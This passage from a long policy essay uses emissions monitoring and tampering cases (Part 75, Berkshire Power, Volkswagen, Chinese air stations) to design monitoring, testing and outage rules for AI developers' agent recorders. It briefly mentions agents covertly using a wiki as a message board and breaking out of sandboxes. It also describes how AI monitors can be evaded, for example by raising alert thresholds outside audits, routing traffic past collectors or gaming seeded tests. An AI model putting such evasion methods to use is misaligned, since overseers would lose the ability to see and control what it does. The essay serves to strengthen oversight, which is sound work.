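0.85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200) = 0.85 ± 0.05

or about 80 to 90%. If the instrument recorded 1,000 real events in the same month, the estimated total is 1,000 ÷ 0.85, or about 1,176. The ends of the interval give totals of roughly 1,110 and 1,250.

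The calculation assumes that all 1,000 recorded events were real. If the labelled sample shows that only 80% were, the estimate falls to 800 ÷ 0.85, or about 941, which is fewer than the instrument recorded. A seeded test alone would not reveal these false positives, because an instrument that flagged everything would record all 200 seeded events and get a perfect score.

A rule could encourage thorough testing by using the lower end of the interval. With 200 seeded events, the company would have to report about 1,250. With 800 and the same capture rate, the interval would narrow to about 82.5 to 87.5%, and the reported figure would fall to about 1,212. As with the bias factor, the company that runs a poor instrument would bear the consequences.

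A corrected total is less useful for AI than for sulphur dioxide. One ton of the gas is much like another, so it doesn't matter which tons the monitor missed. But an estimate of 176 missing connections doesn't identify the servers the agents contacted, and one of them might belong to a hospital. The correction is good enough for tracking trends or enforcing a limit on the total, but a regulator that wants to warn victims needs a higher capture rate.

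### When the estimate fails

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the seeded events resemble real ones. Suppose that, of the 200 seeded events, the instrument recorded 156 of the 160 that were direct connections and 14 of the 40 that went through an intermediate server. The overall capture rate is still 85%. But if half the real events went through an intermediate server, the instrument would have caught only about 66% of them, and 1,000 recorded events would imply roughly 1,509 real ones.

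Officials can fix this by correcting each kind separately. If about 736 of the 1,000 recorded events were direct and 264 were indirect, dividing each number by the capture rate for that kind gives about 755 of each. This works only for kinds of event that the tester thought to include. The 2026 incidents suggest how hard that is, since a tester in early 2026 might well not have thought of agents using a dormant German wiki as a message board.

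Judgements of harm are a further problem, because AI has no standard sample of deception comparable to a certified gas cylinder. Suppose the seeded events are transcripts of an agent misleading its user, and a second team of reviewers decides that 20 of the 30 transcripts the classifier missed were harmless. The capture rate rises from 170 out of 200 (85%) to 170 out of 180 (94%), and the estimated total drops from 1,176 to 1,059. With no change to the classifier, the reviewers' disagreement has moved the estimate by about as much as the sampling error does.

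Written definitions and worked examples can reduce disagreement among reviewers, and a regulator can publish how often reviewers differ. Some disagreement will remain, which is another reason to begin with connections and permission changes.

The interval of 80 to 90% also assumes that the instrument misses each event independently, but misses tend to cluster. A faulty recorder may miss everything that happens on its machine. Two hundred seeded events on one server in one afternoon therefore provide much less evidence than the same number spread across machines and weeks. The tester also needs to choose machines from the full inventory, including any that lack a recorder.

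Finally, someone might recognise the test events and make sure the instrument catches them. That is a form of tampering, which a later section covers.

### Retesting after a change

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. Under Part 75, an owner must recertify a monitor after replacing the analyser or moving the probe. The owner must also recertify it if a change to the plant may significantly alter the gas flow or concentration, even if nobody has touched the monitor.

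AI companies make both kinds of change. A new classifier is like a new analyser, while a new model is more like a change to the plant. A classifier that works well on one model may miss the same behaviour in the next, particularly if the classifier relies on the model's written reasoning. This is less of a risk for a connection counter at the gateway.

Power plants can keep some of the data they collect while they retest a monitor. Once the owner has finished the work and the monitor has passed a single calibration test, new readings become "conditionally valid". The plant then has 168 operating hours to complete a linearity check and 720 to complete an accuracy audit. The conditional readings count if the monitor passes all its tests on time, but if it fails either of these two, the readings since the start of the test period generally become invalid.

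An AI company could do much the same. It might release a new model on Monday, run 20 seeded events that day, and mark its data as conditional until it had completed a full test of 200. But 720 hours is 30 days, and in Kwon and Casper's example the company retrained its system every day through February, so no version would have lasted long enough to finish the test.

For such a company, a fixed schedule would work better than waiting for a change that counts as significant. Each month, the regulator could test whatever version was running. It could also require an immediate retest after a few listed changes, such as a new classifier, a new alert threshold or a new route to the internet. Between monthly tests, daily tests of 20 events would reveal a sudden failure. If the capture rate fell from 85% to 50%, the instrument would record about 10 of the 20 events instead of 17. If it fell only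 to 80%, the instrument would still record about 16, so officials would need several weeks of tests to confirm the fall.

Regular retesting would also help officials interpret a fall in alerts. Suppose a classifier raises 1,000 real alerts in the month before a model change and 700 in the month after, while its capture rate on seeded events drops from 85% to 60%. Dividing alerts by capture rate gives estimated totals of 1,176 and 1,167 events, so the new model would be misbehaving about as often as the old one and the classifier would be missing more of it.

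## Deciding what a missing reading counts as

A recorder that crashes at midnight shows no outside connections until someone restarts it. If officials count those hours as zero, a broken recorder makes the company look better than a working one. If they leave the hours out, they assume that the missing hours resembled the rest, which is risky when the company may have influenced which hours went missing. They can also fill the gap with a figure so high that the company would rather have reported the real one. American power plants have to do this under Part 75, while state and local agencies that measure outdoor air can mostly leave their gaps empty.

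### How Part 75 fills a gap

The substitute value for sulphur dioxide depends on how long the outage lasts and how reliable the monitor has been. The measure of reliability is monitor data availability:

availability = operating hours with valid data ÷ all operating hours × 100

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, an established plant calculates monitor data availability over its last 8,760 operating hours, which is a year of non-stop running. Hours when the plant is idle don't count. In one of EPA's examples, a monitor is down for 15 hours but the unit is off for seven of them, so the outage counts as eight hours. A plant that runs half the time needs two years to accumulate 8,760 hours, and the calculation goes back at most three years.

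The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* then sets four levels. The 90th percentile in the table is the value that readings exceeded in only 10% of hours.

| Availability | Missing hours in 8,760 | Substitute for a short outage | Substitute for a longer outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 438 | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if that is higher |
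| 90% to just under 95% | 439 to 876 | Up to 8 hours: the same average | 95th percentile, or the average if that is higher |
| 80% to just under 90% | 877 to 1,752 | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | More than 1,752 | Highest concentration the stack could produce | The same |

Three invented plants each lose their sulphur dioxide monitor for 30 hours. They differ only in how many hours of data they have lost over the past 8,760. Each monitor read 450 parts per million (ppm) in the hour before the outage and 500 in the hour after. Over the last 720 valid hours, the 90th percentile was 550 ppm and the highest reading was 650. The most each stack could produce is 800 ppm. The true average during the outage was 475 ppm. Each plant emits two tons an hour at 500 ppm, so each plant's true total for the 30 hours was 57 tons.

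| Missing hours | Availability | Substitute value | Tons reported | Tons above the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96.6% | 550 ppm | 66 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 88.6% | 650 ppm | 78 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 77.2% | 800 ppm | 96 | 39 |

The plant's software recalculates availability for every hour of the outage, but 30 hours of outage change it by only about a third of a percentage point, so none of the three plants crosses a threshold. The software also fills in the values automatically.

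The first plant has the most to gain from restoring its monitor quickly. If it had done so after 24 hours, it could have used the average of 475 ppm and reported 45.6 tons. After 25 hours, the higher value applies to the whole outage and the total rises to 55 tons.

### Why repair pays

A substituted ton uses up an allowance just as a measured ton does, so the third plant would surrender 39 allowances for sulphur dioxide it never emitted. Even after it fixed the monitor, any new missing hour would be filled with the maximum value until 248 of the earlier missing hours dropped out of the calculation. If those hours were spread evenly over the past year, that would take about 45 days without another failure. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006) explains that EPA based the thresholds on the past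 reliability of similar monitors and meant the over-reporting to give plants a strong reason to maintain their monitors.

A plant can't avoid the rule by never getting a monitor approved. If its monitor hasn't passed the certification tests by the deadline, it generally has to report the maximum for every hour until the monitor passes or a certified backup takes over.

The rule is less strict when a plant has other evidence. Some plants have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the gas before it reaches the stack. If such a plant can document that its scrubber was working during the outage, it may use lower substitutes at the two worst levels of availability. With availability between 80 and 90%, for example, it can report the highest recent value from hours when the scrubber was running. For hours when it can't document that the scrubber was working, it normally has to report the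 maximum, however reliable its monitor has been.

The incentive depends on the price of an allowance, which has collapsed. At $300, the highest bid in the 2004 auction, the third plant's 39 extra allowances would have cost $11,700. At the $0.35 clearing price recorded in EPA's *2014 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2014), they would have cost about $14. In March 2026 nobody bid, according to EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026). Other trading programmes now also use Part 75, so over-reporting may still cost a plant money in those programmes.

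### What 99.4% availability means

Monitors supplied valid data for 99.4% of the 181 million operating hours that American plants reported between 2015 and 2019. Plants substituted values for the other 1.1 million hours, an average of about 53 in every 8,760. That is far below the 438 hours that a plant can lose before it drops out of the top level. The substituted share was somewhat higher for sulphur dioxide, at 0.9%, and for gas flow, at 1.1%. EPA considers the methods used for about 42% of the substituted hours likely to overestimate emissions.

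These figures show how much data was present, not whether it was accurate. An hour counts as measured if the monitor was running and had passed its required tests. A badly placed probe, or a monitor that someone has learned to fool, can therefore count as measuring for all 8,760 hours of the year.

The figures also don't prove that the substitution rule keeps monitors running. Schakenbach and colleagues, who worked at EPA, attribute much of the high availability to the rule, but they had no comparison group of similar plants without it. Availability was 99.4% in years when sulphur dioxide allowances were already very cheap, so operators must have had other reasons to keep monitors running. They may have wanted to avoid over-reporting in other trading programmes, or have just kept up their existing maintenance routines.

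EPA's *Are your DAHS PMA Calculations Accurate?* (2021) reports several cases in which a plant's availability figure didn't match the agency's. Most of the plants' figures were too low, which could have hurt the plants by making their substitute values higher than the rule required. Programming mistakes explain this better than cheating does. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by calculating availability itself from the times of the readings it receives.

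### When gaps cost nothing

State and local agencies measure outdoor air against national standards, and a county that exceeds them faces expensive controls on its factories. Each monitor typically has to collect only 75% of its required data per quarter, and federal officials ignore the missing days. Many of these agencies also forecast air quality, so they have a fair idea of when pollution will be high.

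Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tend to be off around pollution alerts. They began with a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse that recorded nothing for 13 days in September 2013, a period that included a notorious traffic jam at the nearby George Washington Bridge. An EPA investigation blamed an equipment malfunction. Mu and colleagues examined the monitor's record around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. It normally captured data on 88% of days, but the rate fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert and by almost 29 points at the alert itself. They then gave the alerts random dates 5,000 times, and only 1.4% of the results were as extreme as the actual 10-point drop.

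The same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties flagged roughly 159 (about 12%). Chance alone would flag about 68, so many of these may be false positives. But the excess over chance came from monitors that recorded less around alerts, and the flagged monitors were concentrated in certain places. Phoenix had 23 flagged monitors out of 86, while Chicago had very few despite its large network. Flagged monitors were also more common in counties that were already violating the standards.

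Using readings from neighbouring monitors, Mu and colleagues estimated that fine-particle pollution was above the level of the annual standard on about 23% of the days the flagged monitors missed. EPA officials suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before periods of high pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that, if so, the maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks. Whatever the motive, the record would understate the pollution.

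Gaps known in advance cause a different problem, because polluters can time their emissions around them. From 2001 to 2013, many particle monitors ran only one day in six, on dates that EPA published before the year began. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings, which covered the unmonitored days too, to compare particle pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the difference exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard. There was no such difference at sites that measured every day or at sites where the monitor had been retired.

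The satellite took one snapshot each morning and measured the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe. These limitations apply equally to monitored and unmonitored days, so they don't easily explain a six-day cycle. Zou also found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less, which suggests that some officials were helping to clean the air on monitored days.

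More complete reporting can make regulated companies look worse even as they improve. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, studied a programme that combined electronic reporting with automated auditing. Reports became more complete and pollution discharges fell, but reported violations rose. Officials should expect something similar when an AI developer closes the gaps in its data.

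### What counts as missing for an AI system

Late data and lost data need different rules. If a plant's main recording software fails but a backup device stores the readings, EPA treats them as valid and lets the plant do the calculations later. It doesn't accept a paper chart as the backup, because someone would have to interpret the line. An AI gateway recorder that loses its link to the regulator could likewise keep signed records and send them afterwards. Readings from the outage would count as present, but the regulator should track the delays separately, because a late reading may arrive after the regulator needed it to stop an agent.

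The Part 75 definition of a valid hour would be much too loose for AI. A monitor normally needs only one valid reading in each quarter of an hour, and two in the hour are enough during maintenance. This works for gas, which flows continuously. But an agent can send 40 megabytes in a few seconds, so a recorder that ran for 59 minutes out of 60 could miss the only event of the year. For event counts, the regulator should measure missing time in seconds. The recorder should also send a regular signal that it is running, so that officials can tell a true zero from a recorder failure.

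Some AI signals have an obvious worst value. Part 75 substitutes low figures for missing oxygen readings when a low reading makes the plant's calculated fuel use higher. Similarly, an hour with no safeguard uptime data could count as an hour with the safeguard off.

The sulphur in a plant's coal limits how much sulphur dioxide can leave the stack, but nothing comparable limits how many servers an agent can contact or how much harm it can do there. The nearest equivalent for a data leak is the capacity of the cable. A 10-gigabit connection could carry 27 terabytes in six hours, 675,000 times the leak of 3 March. Reporting 27 terabytes after every six-hour outage would not help officials. It also wouldn't cost the company anything, since AI developers don't have to buy allowances for what their agents do.

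### Four substitutes and an honest outage

Suppose a software update crashes the recorder at a company's gateway at 22:00 on a Friday, and engineers restore it at 04:00. The agents do nothing wrong during those six hours. At another company, a manager switches the recorder off for the same six hours to hide a test in which agents might break out of their sandbox. A good rule would put little burden on the first company while ensuring that the second gains nothing by switching off its recorder.

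| What the gap counts as | Effect on the honest company | Effect on the dishonest company |
|---|---|---|
| The worst recent rate | None, if its recent record is clean | None, for the same reason |
| A presumed incident | An investigation and a report | The same, with some risk that outside evidence exposes the test |
| A fee | A predictable bill | The same bill, which may be a good price for secrecy |
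| An automatic limit on service | Up to six hours of lost work | The test can't run, unless the company gets around the limit |

Substituting the worst recent rate is the option closest to Part 75, but it fails for rare events. A sealed sandbox should have no outside connections, so the highest hourly count in the last 720 hours will usually be zero, and so will the substitute. The method works better for common events. A company that averages 40 an hour, with a recent peak of 120, would report 720 permission changes for the six missing hours instead of about 240. Even then, the higher figure matters only if it triggers something, such as an audit.

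If the regulator presumes an incident, the company has to explain the outage and produce other evidence, such as the cloud provider's traffic records or logs from the machines behind the gateway. That is reasonable for one outage, but a company with many recorders would have many outages. If it had 1,000 recorders, each as reliable as the average power-plant monitor, and every outage lasted an hour, it would have to explain about 144 outages a day. Exempting short gaps would cut the paperwork but could let a short break-in go unrecorded. The regulator could instead require a full account of every long gap and of a random sample of short ones. It should also label these cases as unobserved time in its statistics, so that a crashed recorder isn't counted as a rogue agent. EPA's data already has something similar, a code on each hourly value that shows how the plant obtained it.

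A fee comes closest to an allowance price, and the market can't push it down to 35 cents. The amount is hard to set, though. At $10,000 an hour, the six-hour outage would cost $60,000. OpenAI was spending that much every three hours on its review of past agent runs, but it could be a serious expense for a start-up. The fee could depend on how much computing the recorder covers and rise with the company's total missing time, as Part 75's substitutes do. A rich company might still decide that one hidden test was worth the money.

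A limit on service would automatically pause the agents, or cut off their internet access, whenever the recorder stopped, reducing the chance that anything happens unobserved. In a sandbox this is a modest burden, because engineers can usually save a run and resume it later. For a public product, the limit could do more damage than the recorder's outage. A hospital might depend on an agent to book appointments, and an attacker who could crash the recorder could also shut down the service. Cutting off only the riskier tools would help, as would a second recorder that takes over when the first fails.

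The limit is the best choice for sealed sandboxes, where the interruption affects few outsiders and a missed event could be serious. For public agents, a regulator would do better to combine a backup recorder with a required explanation and a rising fee, and to cut off risky tools only when both recorders are down. The scrubber rule suggests an exception. If independent records show that a sandbox's outside link was physically disconnected during the gap, officials can safely count its outside connections as zero.

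### Looking for patterns in the gaps

An AI regulator could also use the method that Mu and colleagues applied to air monitors. Instead of pollution alerts, it would use dates when trouble was more likely, such as the first day of testing a new model or the start of a hacking evaluation. Officials would compare the recorder's availability around those dates with its availability at other times, then repeat the comparison with random dates.

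If a recorder worked 99.5% of the time over a year but only 94% on the first days of new models' tests, the annual figure would hide the problem. The cause could be innocent, since new models often come with new software, which tends to crash. Officials would therefore treat the pattern as a reason to examine those days, and the company could answer with engineering records that show what failed.

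Planned maintenance needs its own rule, because staff know about it in advance. A company that services its recorder every Sunday at 02:00 gives anyone inside it a regular time to run something unobserved. The simplest remedies are to pause risky runs during maintenance or to keep a second recorder running.

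## Preventing and detecting tampering

Altering a recorder is harder to detect than switching it off, because an altered recorder keeps sending plausible figures, while one that is switched off leaves gaps that officials can count. The table sorts tampering by where in the measurement chain it occurs.

| Where it enters | Documented case | What people did | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the instrument | Air monitoring stations in China | Sprayed water near the station or stuffed the sampler with cotton | Route some traffic past the collector |
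| The instrument's settings | Berkshire Power, Massachusetts | Made the monitors read low, except during audits | Raise an alert threshold and restore it when testers arrive |
| The behaviour under test | Volkswagen diesel cars | Ran the full emissions controls only during tests | Apply stricter filters to accounts that belong to known testers |
| The stored record | Triton Logistics, an American trucking company | Logged driving time under invented drivers | Log an agent's actions under an engineer's account |

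Hash-chained logs would not have exposed any of these cases, because they protect a record from later changes, and these records were false or misleading from the start.

### Berkshire Power

Berkshire Power is a 252-megawatt gas-fired plant in Agawam, Massachusetts. Berkshire Power Company owned it, Power Plant Management Services (PPMS) managed it and supplied the general manager, and the contractor Wood Group employed the people who ran it. At times the plant emitted more nitrogen oxides than its permit allowed. It could have cut its output or shut down for repairs, but either would have cost revenue, according to *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts).

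The general manager instead had the monitors adjusted through Fred Baker, Wood Group's operations and maintenance manager, who had staff make them read about 0.5 ppm below the known value. According to the same office's *Former Berkshire Power Manager Sentenced*, this constant adjustment set off no alarms. An error that small can pass a daily gas check. On a monitor with a span of 10 ppm, for example, the standard 5% limit allows an error of 0.5 ppm.

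Independent testers audited the monitors in the summers of 2009 and 2010. Power Magazine's *Air Emissions Tampering Leads to Felony Charges at Power Plant* describes how Baker told a technician, Scott Paterson, to remove the adjustments before each audit and restore them after the auditors left. The testers therefore examined the monitors without the adjustments, and the plant sent their results to the state and federal regulators. Part 75's bias test is meant to detect monitors that consistently read low, but it can detect only those that read low during the test.

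By 2010 the adjustment was too small to let the plant run at full power within its permit, so staff lowered the readings further. The tampering lasted at least two years. It stopped in March 2011, and prosecutors dated its start to 2008 in Baker's case and to January 2009 in the companies' case.

Wood Group, whose own employees had changed the settings, led the disclosure of the tampering to the regulators, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (2016). No instrument or audit had exposed it. Investigators then discovered that PPMS had also lied to the regional grid operator about when the plant was available to produce power.

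The owner and PPMS pleaded guilty to felonies. They paid $4.25 million in criminal fines and community payments, plus about $3 million to the federal energy regulator for the false statements about availability. Wood Group, by then called EthosEnergy, paid $1.3 million in a civil settlement without admitting the allegations. Baker received 30 months' probation and a $5,000 fine. Paterson also pleaded guilty.

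An AI developer could do the same thing with a classifier, raising its alert threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 for most of the year and lowering it when testers came. Unannounced tests would make this much riskier. Attestation would also help if the chip hashed the settings, including the threshold, as well as the program. Officials would then see the hash change before each announced test and change back afterwards.

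### Air monitoring stations

An air monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an, in north-west China, sent readings to a national centre every hour, which was close to a direct feed. The station belonged to a national network, a private company from another city maintained it, and local people were not allowed to enter.

In February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. During the move a man named in the court record only as Li got the key and memorised the monitors' password. Li and others then stuffed cotton yarn into the samplers to restrict airflow. According to a summary of the court's evidence by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the station's reading for coarse particles fell by 41% between 7 p.m. and 10 p.m. on 5 March, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%.

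The national centre noticed the low figures in an audit the same day. Two of the group went back on 7 and 9 March to delete surveillance footage. In June 2017 a court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. The court reasoned that the sampler was part of the system that processed its readings. By then the false readings had gone into the ministry's rankings of 74 cities.

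A cruder method was to clean the air around the station. In September and October 2017, officials in Xinyu, in Jiangxi province, used mist cannons, which spray fine water droplets to bring down dust. Cities including Beijing use these machines legitimately, but the ministry told China Daily that local leaders in Xinyu had felt great pressure over their air quality assessment and wanted lower readings. The instrument correctly measured the cleaner air around it, but the reading was misleading because it was supposed to represent the whole area.

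Chinese rules on falsified monitoring data, the *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, already listed blocking or spraying a sampling inlet as tampering, but the punishments were light. In Xinyu, officials received warnings and demerit points and the water truck driver lost their job, according to Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018). The ministry admitted that it lacked effective punishments. More cases followed almost immediately, with people spraying water at nine stations in seven cities that December and January, according to Hou's *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (2018).

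A collector at an AI company's gateway can also give a misleading picture if the riskiest agents run on another network, where it would not record their activity. Officials would therefore have to check the collector's coverage against the inventory of machines.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the cars' software used signals such as speed, steering-wheel position and air pressure to detect when they were being tested. A car on laboratory rollers, for instance, can run at speed for a long time without anyone turning the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and cut them back in normal driving, which raised nitrogen oxide emissions to as much as 40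 times the legal level.

Researchers at West Virginia University revealed the difference by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They published their results in 2014, more than five years after the first of these cars went on sale. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted to the software only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

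The regulators' laboratory instruments were accurate, so even hourly calibration would have found nothing wrong. They were misled because they assumed that a car behaves the same way in a test as on the road.

Companies could cheat the seeded test events proposed for AI recorders in the same way. If engineers can recognise the regulator's test connections by their timing or destination, they can make the recorder catch every one and leave it unreliable for other connections. The regulator should therefore vary both, along with the size of the transfer and the machine it starts from. Seeded events should also make up a small share of the recorder's work, so that a company can't improve its score much by handling a few unusual entries with care.

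### Truck logbooks

American truck drivers carrying freight may generally drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. Most must use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records automatically when the truck moves. The engine data doesn't identify the driver, so the driver has to log in.

In December 2022 a truck struck a bus near Williamsburg, Virginia, and three bus passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that the truck's operator, Triton Logistics, had created accounts for fictitious drivers, which let real drivers keep driving after they had used up their legal hours. The board attributed the crash to the driver's fatigue from driving too many hours and listed the fictitious accounts as a contributing factor.

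The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the regulator responsible for the devices, had let manufacturers certify their own products. It published a list of those products and removed any that it later found did not comply. In December 2025 it announced that its staff would review each application and check for fraud before adding a device to the list. These reviews should keep out some products that let companies rewrite drivers' hours. They will do less to stop companies from inventing drivers, because a device that works properly will still record a false name.

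Labels in AI logs are also vulnerable to tampering. A log may correctly show 40 megabytes leaving a machine at 02:14 but attribute the transfer to an engineer when an agent made it. Developers could reduce this risk by giving every agent its own credentials, which the software attaches to each action automatically. Officials could also look for accounts with unusual activity, such as an engineer's account that is active through the night and shows no breaks for holidays.

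### What satellites showed about Chinese smokestacks

These cases concern particular culprits, but a regulator also needs to know roughly how common tampering is across an industry. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) investigated this in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* by comparing smokestack readings with satellite measurements that no plant could alter.

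China tightened its limits for existing coal plants on 1 July 2014. The maximum permitted concentration of sulphur dioxide fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted, densely populated "key regions". Karplus and colleagues collected hourly readings from 256 plants in four provinces from November 2013 to July 2016. For the satellite comparison, they used only the 35 plants that each had at least half the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. They estimated the change in both sets of data after the new limits took effect, adjusting for season and differences between plants, and also for weather in the satellite data.

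| Plants | Fall in stack readings | Fall in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 13.9% | Not compared |
| The 35 relatively isolated plants | 36.8% | 18.3% |
| Isolated plants outside key regions | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Isolated plants in key regions | 50.9% | None |

The study calculated these changes on a logarithmic scale, which overstates large falls. The 50.9% fall is about 40% in ordinary percentage terms.

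Across all 35 plants, satellite readings fell about half as much as stack readings, but that alone is weak evidence of cheating. The satellite readings include all the sulphur dioxide in the circle, even from sources that the new limits did not cover. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of the local capacity, both measures fell by about 27% outside key regions, so the monitors seem to have been broadly right where the limits were looser.

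In key regions the stack readings fell furthest and the satellite readings did not fall at all. Karplus and colleagues looked for innocent explanations:

- Other power plants nearby might have hidden the improvement. The main results held when the sample included only the more isolated plants.
- Winter heating might have added pollution. Dropping the winter months made little difference.
- Factories that the new limits did not cover might have polluted more. Their own monitors showed no significant change, and in key regions the estimate pointed slightly downwards.
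- Something other than the deadline might have caused the change. When the researchers pretended that the deadline had come a year later, they found no comparable fall.

The check on factories is less independent than the others because it relies on the same kind of monitor whose readings the study was checking. Plants could also have shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitors, in which case every reading would have been accurate. The study could not distinguish this from falsified data.

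The estimate for key regions also rests on few plants, probably no more than about a dozen. The satellite result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 20%. If satellite readings had changed in the same proportion to stack readings as in other regions, they would have fallen by about 33%, which is outside that range, so the mismatch is hard to dismiss. But the stack figure is also very uncertain, and Karplus and colleagues called the evidence "suggestive of misreporting", which seems right.

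They also concluded that manipulation was far from universal. After the deadline, plants in key regions reported meeting the new limit in only about half of hours, which means many were openly reporting violations. Others may have used outages. In key regions, reported compliance improved markedly after data gaps that lasted 19 days on average, but there was no such improvement after gaps elsewhere.

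The penalties may have been part of the problem. Historically, a plant in China caught falsifying data faced a lower penalty than one caught exceeding the limit, so a plant already over the limit had little to lose by hiding it.

### China's response in 2026

China's new monitoring regulation, the State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), has been in force since 1 January. It requires live connections and bans companies from interfering with the air or water around a sampling point, changing an instrument's settings without permission, falsely marking an instrument's status and using cheating tools. A company in Berkshire Power's position would break at least the ban on changing settings. Outside firms that falsify data for clients can lose their right to do monitoring work, and the individuals responsible face bans of five or ten years, or for life if they committed a crime.

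An amended judicial interpretation, which tells courts how to apply the criminal law, followed on 30 March. Under it, tampering with automatic monitors while discharging certain pollutants can be a pollution crime. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026) says the amendment clarifies that both companies and their staff can be liable. The amendment also adds pollutants such as particulate matter and total phosphorus, and covers people who supply software for cheating in vehicle emissions tests. Ji (2026) reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that if the same act is also a computer crime, as in Xi'an, the court applies whichever offence carries the heavier punishment.

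The Ecological and Environmental Code, in force since 15 August, closes the gap Karplus and colleagues described between penalties. The source for the Code's fines is the English text in NPC Observer's *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China*.

| Violation | Fine on the company, in yuan |
|---|---|
| Exceeding a discharge limit | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Falsifying monitoring data | 100,000 to 1 million, plus 50,000 to 200,000 for each person directly responsible |
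| Failing to install an automatic monitor or keep it working | 20,000 to 200,000 |

One million yuan is roughly $140,000. Another article adds mandatory production limits, and at least five days' detention for the people responsible, when a company discharges pollutants while evading supervision, for example by tampering with data. Companies therefore now risk heavier penalties for lying about a violation than for admitting it.

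The arrangement in the last row is weaker, because a plant operator who expects to exceed the limit might prefer a broken monitor, for which the maximum fine is a fifth as large. The monitoring regulation treats deliberate damage that distorts the data as falsification, but officials have to prove intent. An AI law could avoid this problem by making the penalty for an unexplained outage at least as heavy as the penalty for whatever the recorder would probably have shown.

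It is too early to say whether the new penalties work. In September 2026, a month after the Code took effect, environment minister Huang Runqiu said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). In a new campaign, the ministry is asking the agencies to inspect themselves and list their problems, and officials will spot-check the lists.

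China has also tried to make tampering physically harder. *Watchdog strengthens monitoring protection* (Hou, 2020) describes four cameras at each of the 1,436 national air stations, alarms for unauthorised entry and a private network for the data. On five days a year, staff also collect samples by hand to check the automatic readings. The national centre took over these stations from local governments in 2016, and it restricts what maintenance contractors may discuss with local officials. After the takeover, people in the city of Linfen tampered with six stations more than 100 times between April 2017 and March 2018, so the head of the centre was too confident in telling Hou that no falsification could escape it.

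### How the cases came to light

| Case | What exposed it | Time since the tampering began |
|---|---|---|
| Berkshire Power | Disclosure by the contractor whose staff had done it | At least two years |
| Xi'an | Unusually low readings in an audit of the data | About two weeks |
| Linfen | Anomalies in the data | Up to a year |
| Xinyu | A ministry inspection | A few months at most |
| Volkswagen | Independent tests on the road | More than five years |
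| Triton Logistics | The investigation of a fatal crash | Not established |

These are only the cases that somebody discovered, so they can't show which method catches the most tampering. But routine tests of the instruments exposed none of them. Berkshire's monitors passed their audits, and Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory tests.

Statistical screening was fastest in Xi'an, where nearby stations sampled much the same air. AI companies are harder to compare with one another. If one developer reports 10 outside connections a month and another reports 200, they may simply run different kinds of agents. Comparisons within one company are more promising, for example between two groups of machines that do similar work. An official could also compare the weeks around each announced test with the rest of the year. At Berkshire, this might have shown readings rising by half a part per million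 for the audit and dropping back afterwards, although changes in the plant's output could have hidden such a small difference.

Screening and satellites also help inspectors decide where to go. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reported that China made nearly 40% fewer on-site checks in 2025 but found problems in a larger share of them. Officials credited satellites and AI. Inspectors who visit only the plants a computer flags will miss any kind of tampering it can't recognise, so some visits should still be random.

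Insiders can reveal facts that outside measurements would not, such as who ordered the tampering. Wood Group's employees took part in the tampering, but the company received a civil settlement while the owner and the manager faced criminal charges. Prosecutors said this was because the company had disclosed information and cooperated. AI developers also rely on outside testers, data-centre operators and suppliers of monitoring software. A similar policy of leniency would give those firms a reason to come forward before their client does.

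### Independent cross-checks for AI

No satellite can see what an AI agent does, but an agent's actions often leave traces on computers that the developer doesn't own.

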